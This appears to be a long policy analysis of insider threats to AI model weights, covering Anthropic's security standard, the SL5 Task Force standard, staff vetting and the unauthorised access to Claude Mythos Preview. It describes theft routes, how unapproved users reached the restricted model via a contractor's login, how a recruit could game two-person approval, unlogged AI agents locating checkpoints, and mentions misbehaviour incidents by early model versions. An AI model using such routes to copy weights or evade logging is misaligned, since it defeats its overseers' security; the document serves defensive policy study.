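The most demanding recommendation on insiders in Anthropic's standard applies to models that could replace all of a company's AI researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A company with such a model should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The standard also recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop operations carried out with a state's help.

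The company's own plan for such models does not include that guarantee. In it, the company promises ambitious research projects on security, which it had launched by April 2026, and an "eyes on everything" system to record all critical AI development work. AI would then search the records for suspicious behaviour by both people and models. This could help catch an insider like Williams, provided someone else controlled the records.

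The difference is clearer for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. The company could keep that promise while still excluding every insider who can reach the weights from the threats its standard covers.

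### How other developers compare

According to rud.is, Anthropic says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Its admission about its own security is credible because it is embarrassing. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, since Anthropic cannot inspect their defences and benefits if its own weakness looks normal. That claim is at least consistent with RAND's 2024 judgement that no company could yet achieve SL5.

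Even if every developer falls short, some may be much easier to steal from than others. OpenAI's statement to Reuters about its repositories and the account of Google's defences given at Ding's trial do not establish how well either company would withstand an insider recruited by a state. Both concern code and documents more than model weights.

Such comparisons matter because some promises in Anthropic's policy depend on what competitors do. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, the company promises to try seriously to match it, but does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. It does promise to delay development if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate AI research has contained the risks better. That promise will rarely have any effect while companies keep the details of their insider controls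 secret.

### Whether to build models before closing the gap

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company replaced this promise in February 2026 because it thought a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones. Critics objected, including thezvi, who wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

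The old promise would not have required Anthropic to pause over this gap. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, so it could meet the standard without being able to stop them.

There is a reasonable case for admitting the gap and continuing to develop models. A company that waited the five years RAND estimated for some SL5 measures might no longer be a leading developer, and its competitors would keep building models that were no better protected. Admitting the gap also lets governments and customers plan around it, and a foreign intelligence service would probably have guessed anyway that a company's most trusted engineers were worth recruiting.

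Theft weakens Anthropic's argument that a pause would let careless developers take the lead. A state that steals the leading model gets much of that lead without training anything, and it can then remove the safeguards that made the developer seem responsible. If Anthropic had not built the model, the state would have had to settle for an older one or steal from another developer.

How much a pause would achieve therefore depends on how far ahead the company is. If a competitor has an equally good model with equally weak protection, the state can steal that one instead, and if an equally good model is free to download, the state doesn't need to steal one. Opinions differ on Anthropic's lead. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, but GLM 5.3 is available without such restrictions and, according to rud.is, is just as capable. However, thezvi thinks "Model 2", which Anthropic keeps for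 internal use, is probably the best model in the world.

Anthropic's policy partly follows this reasoning. The company promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue that the risks, including those from its own staff, are contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A theft could end that lead, and so release the company from the promise just after the danger it was meant to prevent had occurred.

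## The SL5 standard and the vetting of staff

The SL5 standard is a set of security requirements for AI companies that want to protect their models from the most capable states, including states that recruit a company's own employees. Anthropic's standard excludes the threat from such employees. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) call *SL5 Standard for AI Security* a preliminary draft and expect to revise it heavily. They released it in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, which updated it in June.

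The task force is a non-profit that began work in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, by 2028 or 2029. The standard is voluntary. About 100 people work on the technical side, including engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, but add that these people do not necessarily endorse the document.

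### An overlay on a government catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that government agencies and many contractors use. The controls are generic and leave blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control restricts who may enter a building unescorted and lets the organisation choose what authorisation those people need. The SL5 standard fills in that blank with its highest vetting level. Security specialists call a document that tailors the catalogue this way an overlay.

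The web version of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to an existing catalogue of controls because high-security organisations have long relied on that catalogue, and a company that already follows it can easily see what SL5 adds. A company would also need most of the controls in existing government baselines, which the task force plans to map later.

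The first 43 concern facilities, hardware and workforce, which take years to prepare. A chip designer has to include security features before manufacturing starts, and shielding a finished building is difficult. A company also needs investigators, monitoring staff and legal advice before it can vet people thoroughly. The task force hopes that a company with all this in place could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding it needed to.

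### Screening and continuous evaluation

Under the standard, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances, and the company checks it against sources a private employer can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews employees and their references.

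Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. From SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. If Linwei Ding's job at Google had been at SenL-4, he would have had to disclose his dealings with a Chinese company and his five months in China. A thief can ignore such rules, but doing so gives the company a reason to act before it can prove a theft.

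The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Both intervals are more than twice the six months RAND recommended for people with access to the weights at SL3, a much lower level of security. Continuous monitoring therefore has to catch changes between screenings. For most staff, it consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, while the company closely watches what SenL-5 custodians do on the most sensitive systems.

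An insider-threat team combines information from the security, legal and human resources departments and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. NIST includes human resources because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. Spreading the work across departments should also make it harder for one suspect to steer an inquiry, as Peter Williams had the chance to do.

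Privacy law may limit this monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether it is feasible in Illinois and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and conceal it. NIST's catalogue has a control for this, but the SL5 overlay does not include it, perhaps because the task force plans to add government baselines that already contain it. The closest SL5 control is dual authorisation, the two-person form of multi-party authorisation. Two people must approve an operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. A company can enforce the two-person requirement by splitting a cryptographic key between them.

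NIST suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Suppose a company has 20 custodians, and two of them work for the same foreign state. If each request goes at random to one of the other 19 custodians, one recruit has about a 5 per cent chance of getting the other as approver. But a recruit who often makes legitimate requests can wait until the accomplice is assigned. After 13 requests, the chance that this has happened at least once is just over 50 per cent. Rotation therefore works best when requests to copy the weights are rare.

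Dual authorisation also does not determine who controls the logs, so a company that adopted only the overlay could let one of the approvers manage the records of both approvers' actions.

### Physical entry

All equipment on the protected network has to be in a "red zone" built to standards based on those for rooms where US officials handle intelligence secrets. Each entrance has two interlocking doors with a small space between them, sensors to stop anyone from following another person through, and more than one identity check. An employee there could not sign in an absent colleague just by scanning a badge, as someone at Google did for Ding.

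Only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone unescorted. They must escort everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, and two authorised people must be present at all times. These rules would make it much harder to copy files onto a portable drive unseen.

The March draft may apply the rule too widely, however, because red zones include the offices where researchers use the protected network. Read literally, the rule would require almost every researcher there to have the highest level of vetting or be escorted all day. The SL5 Task Force's later *Personnel Screening* refers instead to unescorted access to weight enclaves, the smaller areas that hold the weights, so the task force may be narrowing the rule.

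Red zones also ban microphones, cameras and wireless devices. The ban would cover a recorder like the one OpenAI found, but only if executives met in a red zone. A company that only wants to protect its weights and encryption keys from theft can choose a smaller set of building requirements than one that also wants to protect its research ideas.

The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a red zone meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification is weakest against a senior insider like Williams.

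### Isolated networks

The protected network has no connection to outside networks, and the weight enclaves inside it are even more isolated. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, but the standard does not yet specify a speed because it will depend on the size of the model.

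Isolation works better against hackers than against insiders, as Williams showed when he carried files out of an isolated network. The SL5 design also requires staff to carry data out at times. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, so any transfer too large for the speed limit has to travel on an encrypted drive. That drive will sometimes hold a complete model, and the weights will be safe only if the person carrying it cannot also get the key.

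### Commercial checks and government clearances

All these controls depend on choosing trustworthy people, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private employers can do this well enough alone. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that a standard commercial background check typically covers only criminal records and past employment. It can reveal a fraud conviction or an invented job, but not heavy debt or contact with a foreign intelligence service.

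The investigation for a US security clearance is much broader. Investigators examine the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. They also take fingerprints and may use a polygraph. They want to know whether the applicant is reliable and whether anyone could bribe or blackmail them.

The government also continues to check people after clearing them. According to PolicyRisk, the law requires agencies to combine government, commercial and credit data with social media and watchlists. The SL5 standard's private vetting falls between a commercial check and a clearance:

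| | Commercial check | SL5's private vetting | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record and past jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finances, foreign contacts and travel | Usually no | Employee discloses them, and company verifies what it can | Yes, with the help of government records |
| Government watchlists | No | Only with government help | Yes |
| Penalty for lying | Loss of the job | Loss of the job | Loss of the job and possible prosecution |

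An AI company cannot get security clearances for its engineers on its own, because an applicant needs a government sponsor and a job that requires classified information, according to a RAND study of federal vetting. Model weights are normally a company's private property, so working with them does not qualify an engineer for a clearance. But the government also vets people for some national security positions that involve no classified information, according to its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. The same kind of investigation could therefore work for AI staff if the law allowed it.

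### What neither kind of vetting finds

Vetting checks a person's past and present for signs of trouble, but someone may decide to steal years later, as Williams did. Even the strict vetting of US intelligence staff did not stop Ana Montes from spying for Cuba.

Repeated screening helps only if there is evidence to find. Ding's thefts went undetected for 19 months, so he would have been screened once even on an 18-month cycle. He could have lied on the form, but a search for outside business interests might have found the company he ran in China. Williams would have gone through at least two 13-month cycles before the FBI questioned him. A financial check might still have missed his crimes, because the broker paid him in cryptocurrency and his salary was large enough to explain expensive watches and holidays.

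Delaney and colleagues suggest that when thorough vetting flags few employees, this can count as evidence of safety. But vetting can also flag few employees because it misses people, and a trained foreign agent will have prepared a clean record.

Vetting will also flag many loyal people. Suppose a foreign state has recruited one of a company's 1,000 employees. If the screening has a 70 per cent chance of flagging the recruit and a 5 per cent chance of flagging anyone else, it will flag about 50 loyal employees. Each flagged employee then has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of being the recruit. That may justify a closer look or a temporary limit on access, but dismissing everyone flagged would mean firing about 50 loyal employees and would still leave a 30 per cent chance of missing the recruit.

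### Clearance-like vetting for AI staff

Gekker and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Better background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. The experts evidently thought vetting was worth the effort, but less important than measures such as confidential computing or sharing information about incidents.

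The agenda describes two ways the government could vet AI company staff. It could extend security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could carry out tailored investigations that use only parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Tailored investigations seem better suited to staff who handle no classified information. They would include the foreign intelligence check, which companies are least able to do themselves, and could spare employees questions about their mental health.

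Gekker and colleagues also recommend clearing whole companies to handle classified material, so that they could receive secret intelligence about threats. Even vetted staff would see only what their work required. They cite Ding's conviction for stealing secrets for China's benefit as part of their case, but this example is weaker now that he has been cleared of espionage.

The task force's revised screening control similarly offers two options. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to approve. This gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal authority. The other is the five-level private system, which companies can adopt on their own, though it would work much better if the government shared information.

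The partnership path already has some official support. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models. The help it listed included "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

Compulsory vetting of private employees also has a precedent. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires nuclear power plant operators to vet workers before letting them enter sensitive areas unescorted. The commission has a clear legal mandate to require this, and an equivalent scheme for AI would need one too.

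### North Korean remote workers

Gekker and colleagues report that North Korean operatives have repeatedly got remote IT jobs at American companies by using stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some use "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps company laptops running so that the workers appear to be logging in from inside the country.

KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had applied under a real American's identity and passed four video interviews. The background check correctly found that the American had a clean record, but nobody had confirmed that the applicant was that person. The company discovered the deception after the laptop it sent him started loading malware.

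KnowBe4 needed to check that the applicant was the American he claimed to be, for example by meeting him in person with his documents and confirming that the same person turned up for work. A more thorough investigation of the American's past would not have helped. Fingerprints would have exposed the impostor only if the American's prints were already on file.

These schemes are large, although they seem mainly meant to earn wages for the North Korean government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to 102 months in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme had placed workers at more than 300 companies and brought in more than $17 million. A state seeking AI models could use the same method, although this case does not establish that North Korea was after them.

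The SL5 standard's physical rules would keep such a worker away from the weights, because nobody can reach the protected network without entering a red zone. Remote staff and contractors at companies below SL5 may still be able to reach valuable code and documents. Identity checks don't stop people like Ding and Williams, who worked under their own names.

### Nationality

US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so copying the system strictly would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies rely on. Officials in the Trump administration considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Just Security reports that industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. Companies began to worry about a ban again that month when the Commerce Department placed controls on some of Anthropic's models. The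 department lifted the controls after two weeks of negotiation, but the settlement covered only those models.

Many researchers of Chinese origin have reason to distrust official scrutiny. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Under the initiative, prosecutors also charged academics with hiding ties to China, and several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four months later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said it had contributed to a perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

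The initiative's history is a warning for any system that relies on employees to report foreign contacts, as the SL5 standard does from SenL-3 upwards. Employees with family and former colleagues abroad have far more to report, so they have more chances to make an innocent omission that looks like concealment. Clear rules on what counts as a contact, and a chance to correct mistakes without punishment, would reduce that danger.

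Foreign ties still matter in vetting because staff can be coerced through relatives abroad, but nationality is a poor substitute for asking about those ties directly. Ahmad Abouammo, who worked for Saudi Arabia while employed at Twitter, was a US citizen, as was Montes. Williams came from one of America's closest allies.

Even if foreign nationals were five times as likely as citizens to be recruited by an outsider, a ban on employing them would exclude mostly loyal people. If the risk were 0.5 per cent for each foreign national and 0.1 per cent for each citizen, the company would lose 199 loyal employees for every person it kept out who would have been recruited. The outsider could then concentrate on recruiting the citizens who remained.

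A fairer system would ask everyone the same questions about foreign payments, business interests and vulnerable relatives, though it would still affect people born abroad more. If someone had a vulnerable relative, a company could reduce this effect by offering help, or requiring a second approval for sensitive actions, before it considered refusing that person a job.

US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and Nevo accepts that better screening may require exceptions to employment law. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. It may be impossible to check someone's past if their home government will not cooperate or is itself the suspected recruiter.

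### Research speed and talent

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive vetting could slow research, make companies less attractive to the best researchers, and leave a company dependent on a few approved people. Some who refuse to be vetted might join a foreign competitor and take with them the knowledge that vetting was supposed to protect.

The SL5 standard limits the burden by applying its strictest rules only to the enclaves. Elsewhere on the protected network, researchers and AI models can run experimental code in confined environments before anyone has fully reviewed it. Researchers who need direct access to the weights would still be unable to try out code as they go. Training a single model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only on physical drives.

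Supporters of the task force's approach reply that it prepares companies for SL5 without requiring them to operate at that level now. This is a good answer for buildings and chips, which a company can leave unused or use at a lower level of security, but it is less convincing for staff. A company that wants to be ready within six months has to vet many of its researchers in advance, so they would undergo intrusive checks years before anyone decided that SL5 was necessary, if anyone ever did.

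### Staff who raise concerns

A company could use vetting against employees who criticise it. An employee who fears losing a clearance may hesitate to contact a regulator or a journalist, and monitoring meant to catch spies could also reveal who had done so. The five people who told Reuters about security problems at OpenAI disclosed information that the public had good reason to want. Silencing people like them could make a company's security worse.

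A 2012 presidential directive prohibits US agencies from revoking a government employee's security clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing. That rule would not automatically apply to a private vetting system run by an AI company, whose managers might also be the people an employee wanted to report.

Companies could provide similar protection by letting a body independent of the employee's managers decide on access. That body would have to give its reasons and allow an appeal. The contract could also state that reporting a danger to a regulator is never a security violation. These safeguards would slow the removal of a real spy, so the company would need the power to suspend access at once. It would also have to guarantee a prompt review and full pay during the suspension.

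### Who would pay

Nevo's essay, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a national AI security sprint over two to three years, coordinated by the White House. CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would develop the screening process for AI staff. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead the construction of highly secure data centres, starting with small prototypes. The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies.

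The case for public money is that a company bears only part of the harm when a state compromises its models. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, and the backdoor does not affect the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that spend less.

But stolen weights can also cost the developer a great deal, so it has reason to pay a substantial share. Gekker and colleagues want the government to help with measures that mainly protect national security, through direct funding, tax incentives or promises to buy from companies that reach a given security level. They also suggest requiring every company to meet the same minimum standard, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage without a subsidy.

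On this reasoning, companies should pay for ordinary screening, monitoring and dual authorisation, which protect their own property. The government should pay for checks against intelligence records, because only it can do them. The cost of the data centres is harder to divide, because a secure building protects both national security and the company's most valuable product. If taxpayers contribute, they might reasonably expect something in return, such as a share of the computing power.

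Some of the people making these proposals could profit from them. Three employees of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, co-wrote the security agenda. They disclose that several of its recommendations, including public-private partnerships, could expand their market, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. Thiergart has founded a company, also called Security Level 5, to help AI developers reach that level, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. People who understand this kind of security often work in the business, so their interest is not a reason to dismiss the proposals, but it is a good reason to get independent cost estimates.

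Several measures were already before Congress when the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, in October 2026. In 2025 the Intelligence Authorization Act included a mandate for an AI security playbook covering insider threats and the protection of weights, according to ClearanceJobs. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly later introduced a bill that would direct the National Security Agency to issue guidance against foreign theft and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Gekker and colleagues also cite a proposal in the annual defence bill to set insider-threat requirements for companies that supply AI to the Department of Defense. A playbook or guidance would cost little, but companies could ignore it. Contract requirements would be harder to ignore, though a company could avoid them by not selling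 to the military.

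## Whether an unreleased model is easier to steal than a public one

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them, which may be weeks or months before the public can use the model. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. They make this claim in a footnote to explain why they say little about outside hackers in their guide to internal models. The claim covers outsiders who attack a company directly, and they treat outsiders who work with an insider as a separate danger. Collusion could therefore still be easier before a model's release than after it.

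Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model and gave it to selected partners on 7 April. A group that Anthropic had not approved was reportedly using it that same day.

### The limited release

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. One of the partners, CrowdStrike, had dismissed an insider six months earlier for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders.

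The partners could send the model prompts and read its answers without needing the weight files. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at these companies probably had access. This is an outsider's guess, but it is plausible, since 40 people at each of 50 organisations would make 2,000.

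Anthropic offered the model through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At launch, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered it in only one data-centre region, northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). A later AWS documentation page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, also lists Melbourne.

Public models are available much more widely. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists 33 regions for a model that Anthropic had released two months earlier, and AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists 35 for a newer model. These figures probably overstate the number of places that hold the weights, because AWS can forward a customer's request from one region to another. Its tables for forwarding Opus 4.6 requests within North America, Europe and Australasia name 17 regions as destinations. That figure does not count copies of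 the weights, since one region can hold many.

The limited release did less to reduce the number of outside companies involved. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice-president, announced a private preview for selected customers on 7 April, and Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026) shows that the model was in Microsoft's catalogue that month. So all three cloud companies presumably had the weights on their machines, as they would for a public Anthropic model.

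### How an unapproved group got access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents it had seen.

The group met on the chat service Discord, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group combined that member's login details with information from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the Mercor data revealed how Anthropic had named and stored earlier models, which helped the group guess where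 to find the new one.

Such names can be easy to guess. AWS's public documentation identifies Opus 5 as "anthropic.claude-opus-5" and the restricted model as "anthropic.claude-mythos-preview". There is no evidence that the group used these identifiers, and a correct guess would have been useless without a working login. The model's existence was also no longer a secret by then, because Anthropic had exposed details of it in a publicly accessible database, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

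The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, which Tom's Hardware says was to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and said it had detected no compromise of its own systems.

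The Next Web's later article about data-labelling contractors who had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks probably describes the same incident, since Bloomberg's report came out on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. The accounts differ on the method. The later one describes a flaw that gave the contractors a key to Anthropic's models. They could both be right if the group used the contractor's login to get into the vendor's systems and the flaw to get from there to the model.

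The Next Web reported in April that someone still employed at the contractor appeared to have helped the group, at least in part. A contractor who knowingly gives outsiders access to a restricted model is acting as a spy's recruit might. But the incident has no known link to a government or criminal gang, so it is evidence of how an insider could share a restricted model, not a confirmed case of collusion.

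As far as the public reports show, the group got in through a vendor that helps Anthropic develop its models, not through a Glasswing partner or a cloud company. A company needs such vendors before release as well as after, so having fewer customers and serving sites would not have closed this route. It is unclear from the reports whether the contractor could have accessed Mythos Preview before 7 April. If he could, the weakness already existed while the model was supposedly internal.

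Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. A capable state could probably have used the same route, but he offered no evidence that one did.

### Why an internal model might be harder to steal

Delaney and colleagues give little argument for their claim. The following reasons are a reconstruction of what could support it.

An unreleased model is copied onto far fewer servers than a public one, because it serves a few thousand employees instead of millions of customers. This leaves hackers fewer machines to attack and criminal groups fewer technicians to bribe.

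The servers that hold an unreleased model can also be in fewer places. A company serving the public wants data centres near its customers so that answers arrive quickly, and some customers want their data to stay in their own region. If only staff at one or two offices use the model, a few data centres can be enough, and these are easier to guard than dozens.

An internal model may also need fewer outside companies to host it. Each cloud company that runs a model adds administrators and repair staff whom the developer did not hire and may not be able to vet. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, an outsider has to recruit one of the developer's people.

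An unreleased model has no public service for outsiders to probe for flaws. Outsiders also cannot send it prompts, collect its answers and train their own model to imitate them.

The Mythos case supports some of these reasons better than others. Anthropic started with far fewer AWS regions than it used for its public models, but it did not use fewer cloud companies. The model may have been running on rented machines even before it was announced, because Anthropic relies on other companies for computing power.

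A restricted model that shares its weights with a public one may not have fewer copies. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, and it offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. If the configurations differ only in their safeguards, every server that runs Fable 5 also holds the weights a thief would need for Mythos 5, and restricting who can use Mythos 5 does not protect them.

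### Why access might be looser before release

RAND warned that some research tools need full access to the weights. A company can remove much of that access once the model is finished and deployed, but doing so earlier would slow development.

Researchers working on an unreleased model may also change their code many times a day, and requiring approval for each change would slow their work. A public service can run the same approved software for weeks, and a second person can review each update. A malicious change is therefore easier to hide in research code, particularly if the team is used to experiments that behave strangely.

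Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often go through short-lived variants and experimental alterations. Each variant may be a new set of files, and someone has to decide who can open them. Training also leaves behind checkpoints, and one saved shortly before the end may be almost as good as the finished model. An internal model can therefore have fewer copies in service than a public model but more in storage, where the older ones may go unmonitored.

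Some of these variants are especially useful to a thief. Anthropic made helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview during training, and someone who stole one would not have to remove the safeguards. That advantage probably matters less than the number of additional people who handle such versions.

People outside the company also have access to some models before the public does. For example, contractors spent three weeks testing GPT-5 for safety before OpenAI released it. Such testing is valuable, and testers usually need only to send prompts.

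A company may also start using a model before putting all the necessary controls in place. Developers generally match their security to a model's capabilities, which they learn about by testing it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

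That review assessed whether the model would misbehave, not whether someone could steal it. Anthropic's ASL-3 security controls had also been in force for nine months by then. The danger is greatest when a new model turns out to need stronger protection than the one before it, because some staff already have the access they need to copy it.

An internal model can itself help a dishonest employee carry out a theft. Delaney and colleagues note that these models often have access to training systems, private code and even weights. An engineer who does not know where a company stores its checkpoints could ask an AI agent to find them. If the agent's activity were not logged, as was the case with one Anthropic employee's agents, the search might leave no record.

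There is little evidence that access is looser before release. The unlogged agents and the contractor's access to Mythos Preview are two examples from one company, and neither involved copying weights. Better evidence would be the number of people who can copy a model's weights before and after its release. Delaney and colleagues want companies to give regulators such counts in confidence, so outsiders might not see them.

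### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the two sets of reasons compare. Suppose each site that serves a model has a 1 per cent chance of a theft during a given period, and there is a separate chance that a theft happens through the developer's own staff. If k is the number of sites, s is the chance of theft through staff and all these chances are independent, then:

Chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.99ᵏ × (1 − s)

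The table compares a public model at 20 sites with an internal model at three. The percentages and numbers of sites are invented.

| Model | Theft through a site | Theft through staff | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 20 sites | 18.2% | 5% | 22.3% |
| Internal, three sites, same staff access | 3.0% | 5% | 7.8% |
| Internal, three sites, looser research access | 3.0% | 20% | 22.4% |

If staff have the same access to both models, the internal model is about a third as likely to be stolen as the public one. If looser research access raises the risk of theft by staff to 20 per cent, that advantage disappears. The internal model is still much safer from outsiders who attack the sites, but it is four times as likely as the public model to be stolen by an insider. The claim by Delaney and colleagues can therefore be right about outsiders even if collusion is easier before release.

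Staff risk can increase fourfold without a huge number of people having access. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of being recruited, the figure used to illustrate RAND's limits, the risk that at least one is recruited is 5 per cent with about 50 people and 20 per cent with about 220. A large research team could easily account for the extra 170 or so people.

The example oversimplifies by treating all theft at the sites as the work of outsiders, when a technician at a cloud company can also collude with a foreign government. If half of each site's 1 per cent risk comes from its own workers, the total insider risk is about 14 per cent for the public model and 21 per cent for the internal model with looser access. Collusion is still easier before release, but the gap is much smaller than the fourfold difference in risk from the developer's own staff. On these figures, the internal model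 has the higher insider risk once the risk from the developer's staff passes about 13 per cent.

The sites may not be independent, either. If they all run the same software, one flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case, 20 sites are no riskier than one, and the public model's total risk falls from 22.3 to about 6 per cent. Having fewer sites would then give the internal model no advantage, and any loosening of staff access would make it easier to steal than the public model. The strength of the claim depends heavily on how much risk each new site adds.

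### How long the model stays internal

A thief also has far more time to steal a model after its release, because public models stay in service for much longer than the six weeks of Mythos Preview's internal stage. AWS lists an end date for Opus 4.6 of no sooner than a year after its launch. If the percentages in the example are annual and the two stages are equally easy for a thief, a model with a 22.4 per cent chance of being stolen in a year has only about a 2.9 per cent chance of being stolen in six weeks.

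A released model was once internal too, so it is at least as likely to be stolen over its whole life as during its internal stage alone. Comparing the daily risk of theft before and after release is more useful, because a company can use that to decide when to tighten its controls.

If a company never releases a model, the model stays in the research environment, where access is loose. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would also help competitors. A company that keeps such a model internal would need controls at least as strict as those for a public model, since it would never have to review them for a release.

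### What the thief gains

Even if an internal model is harder to steal, a state may prefer it because it is worth more. In the example with equal staff access, the public model is nearly three times as likely to be stolen. A single attacker whose chances had the same ratio would gain more on average from trying to steal the internal model if it valued that model more than about three times as much as the public one.

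An internal model could easily be worth that much if it can do something that no public model can. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A government that had stolen the model in March might have found some of the same flaws before they were fixed.

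This kind of value can disappear quickly. Once Glasswing's partners had fixed the flaws, a stolen copy would have been less useful against their software. A theft may therefore have been most damaging during internal use, before any outside organisation could use the model to defend itself.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Tom's Hardware notes that older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly and perhaps less well. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", but he is the chief executive of a competitor, OpenAI. An early internal version may also be less useful to a thief than the finished model, because it could be capable but unreliable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, nearly all the severe incidents of misbehaviour that Anthropic recorded involved earlier versions.

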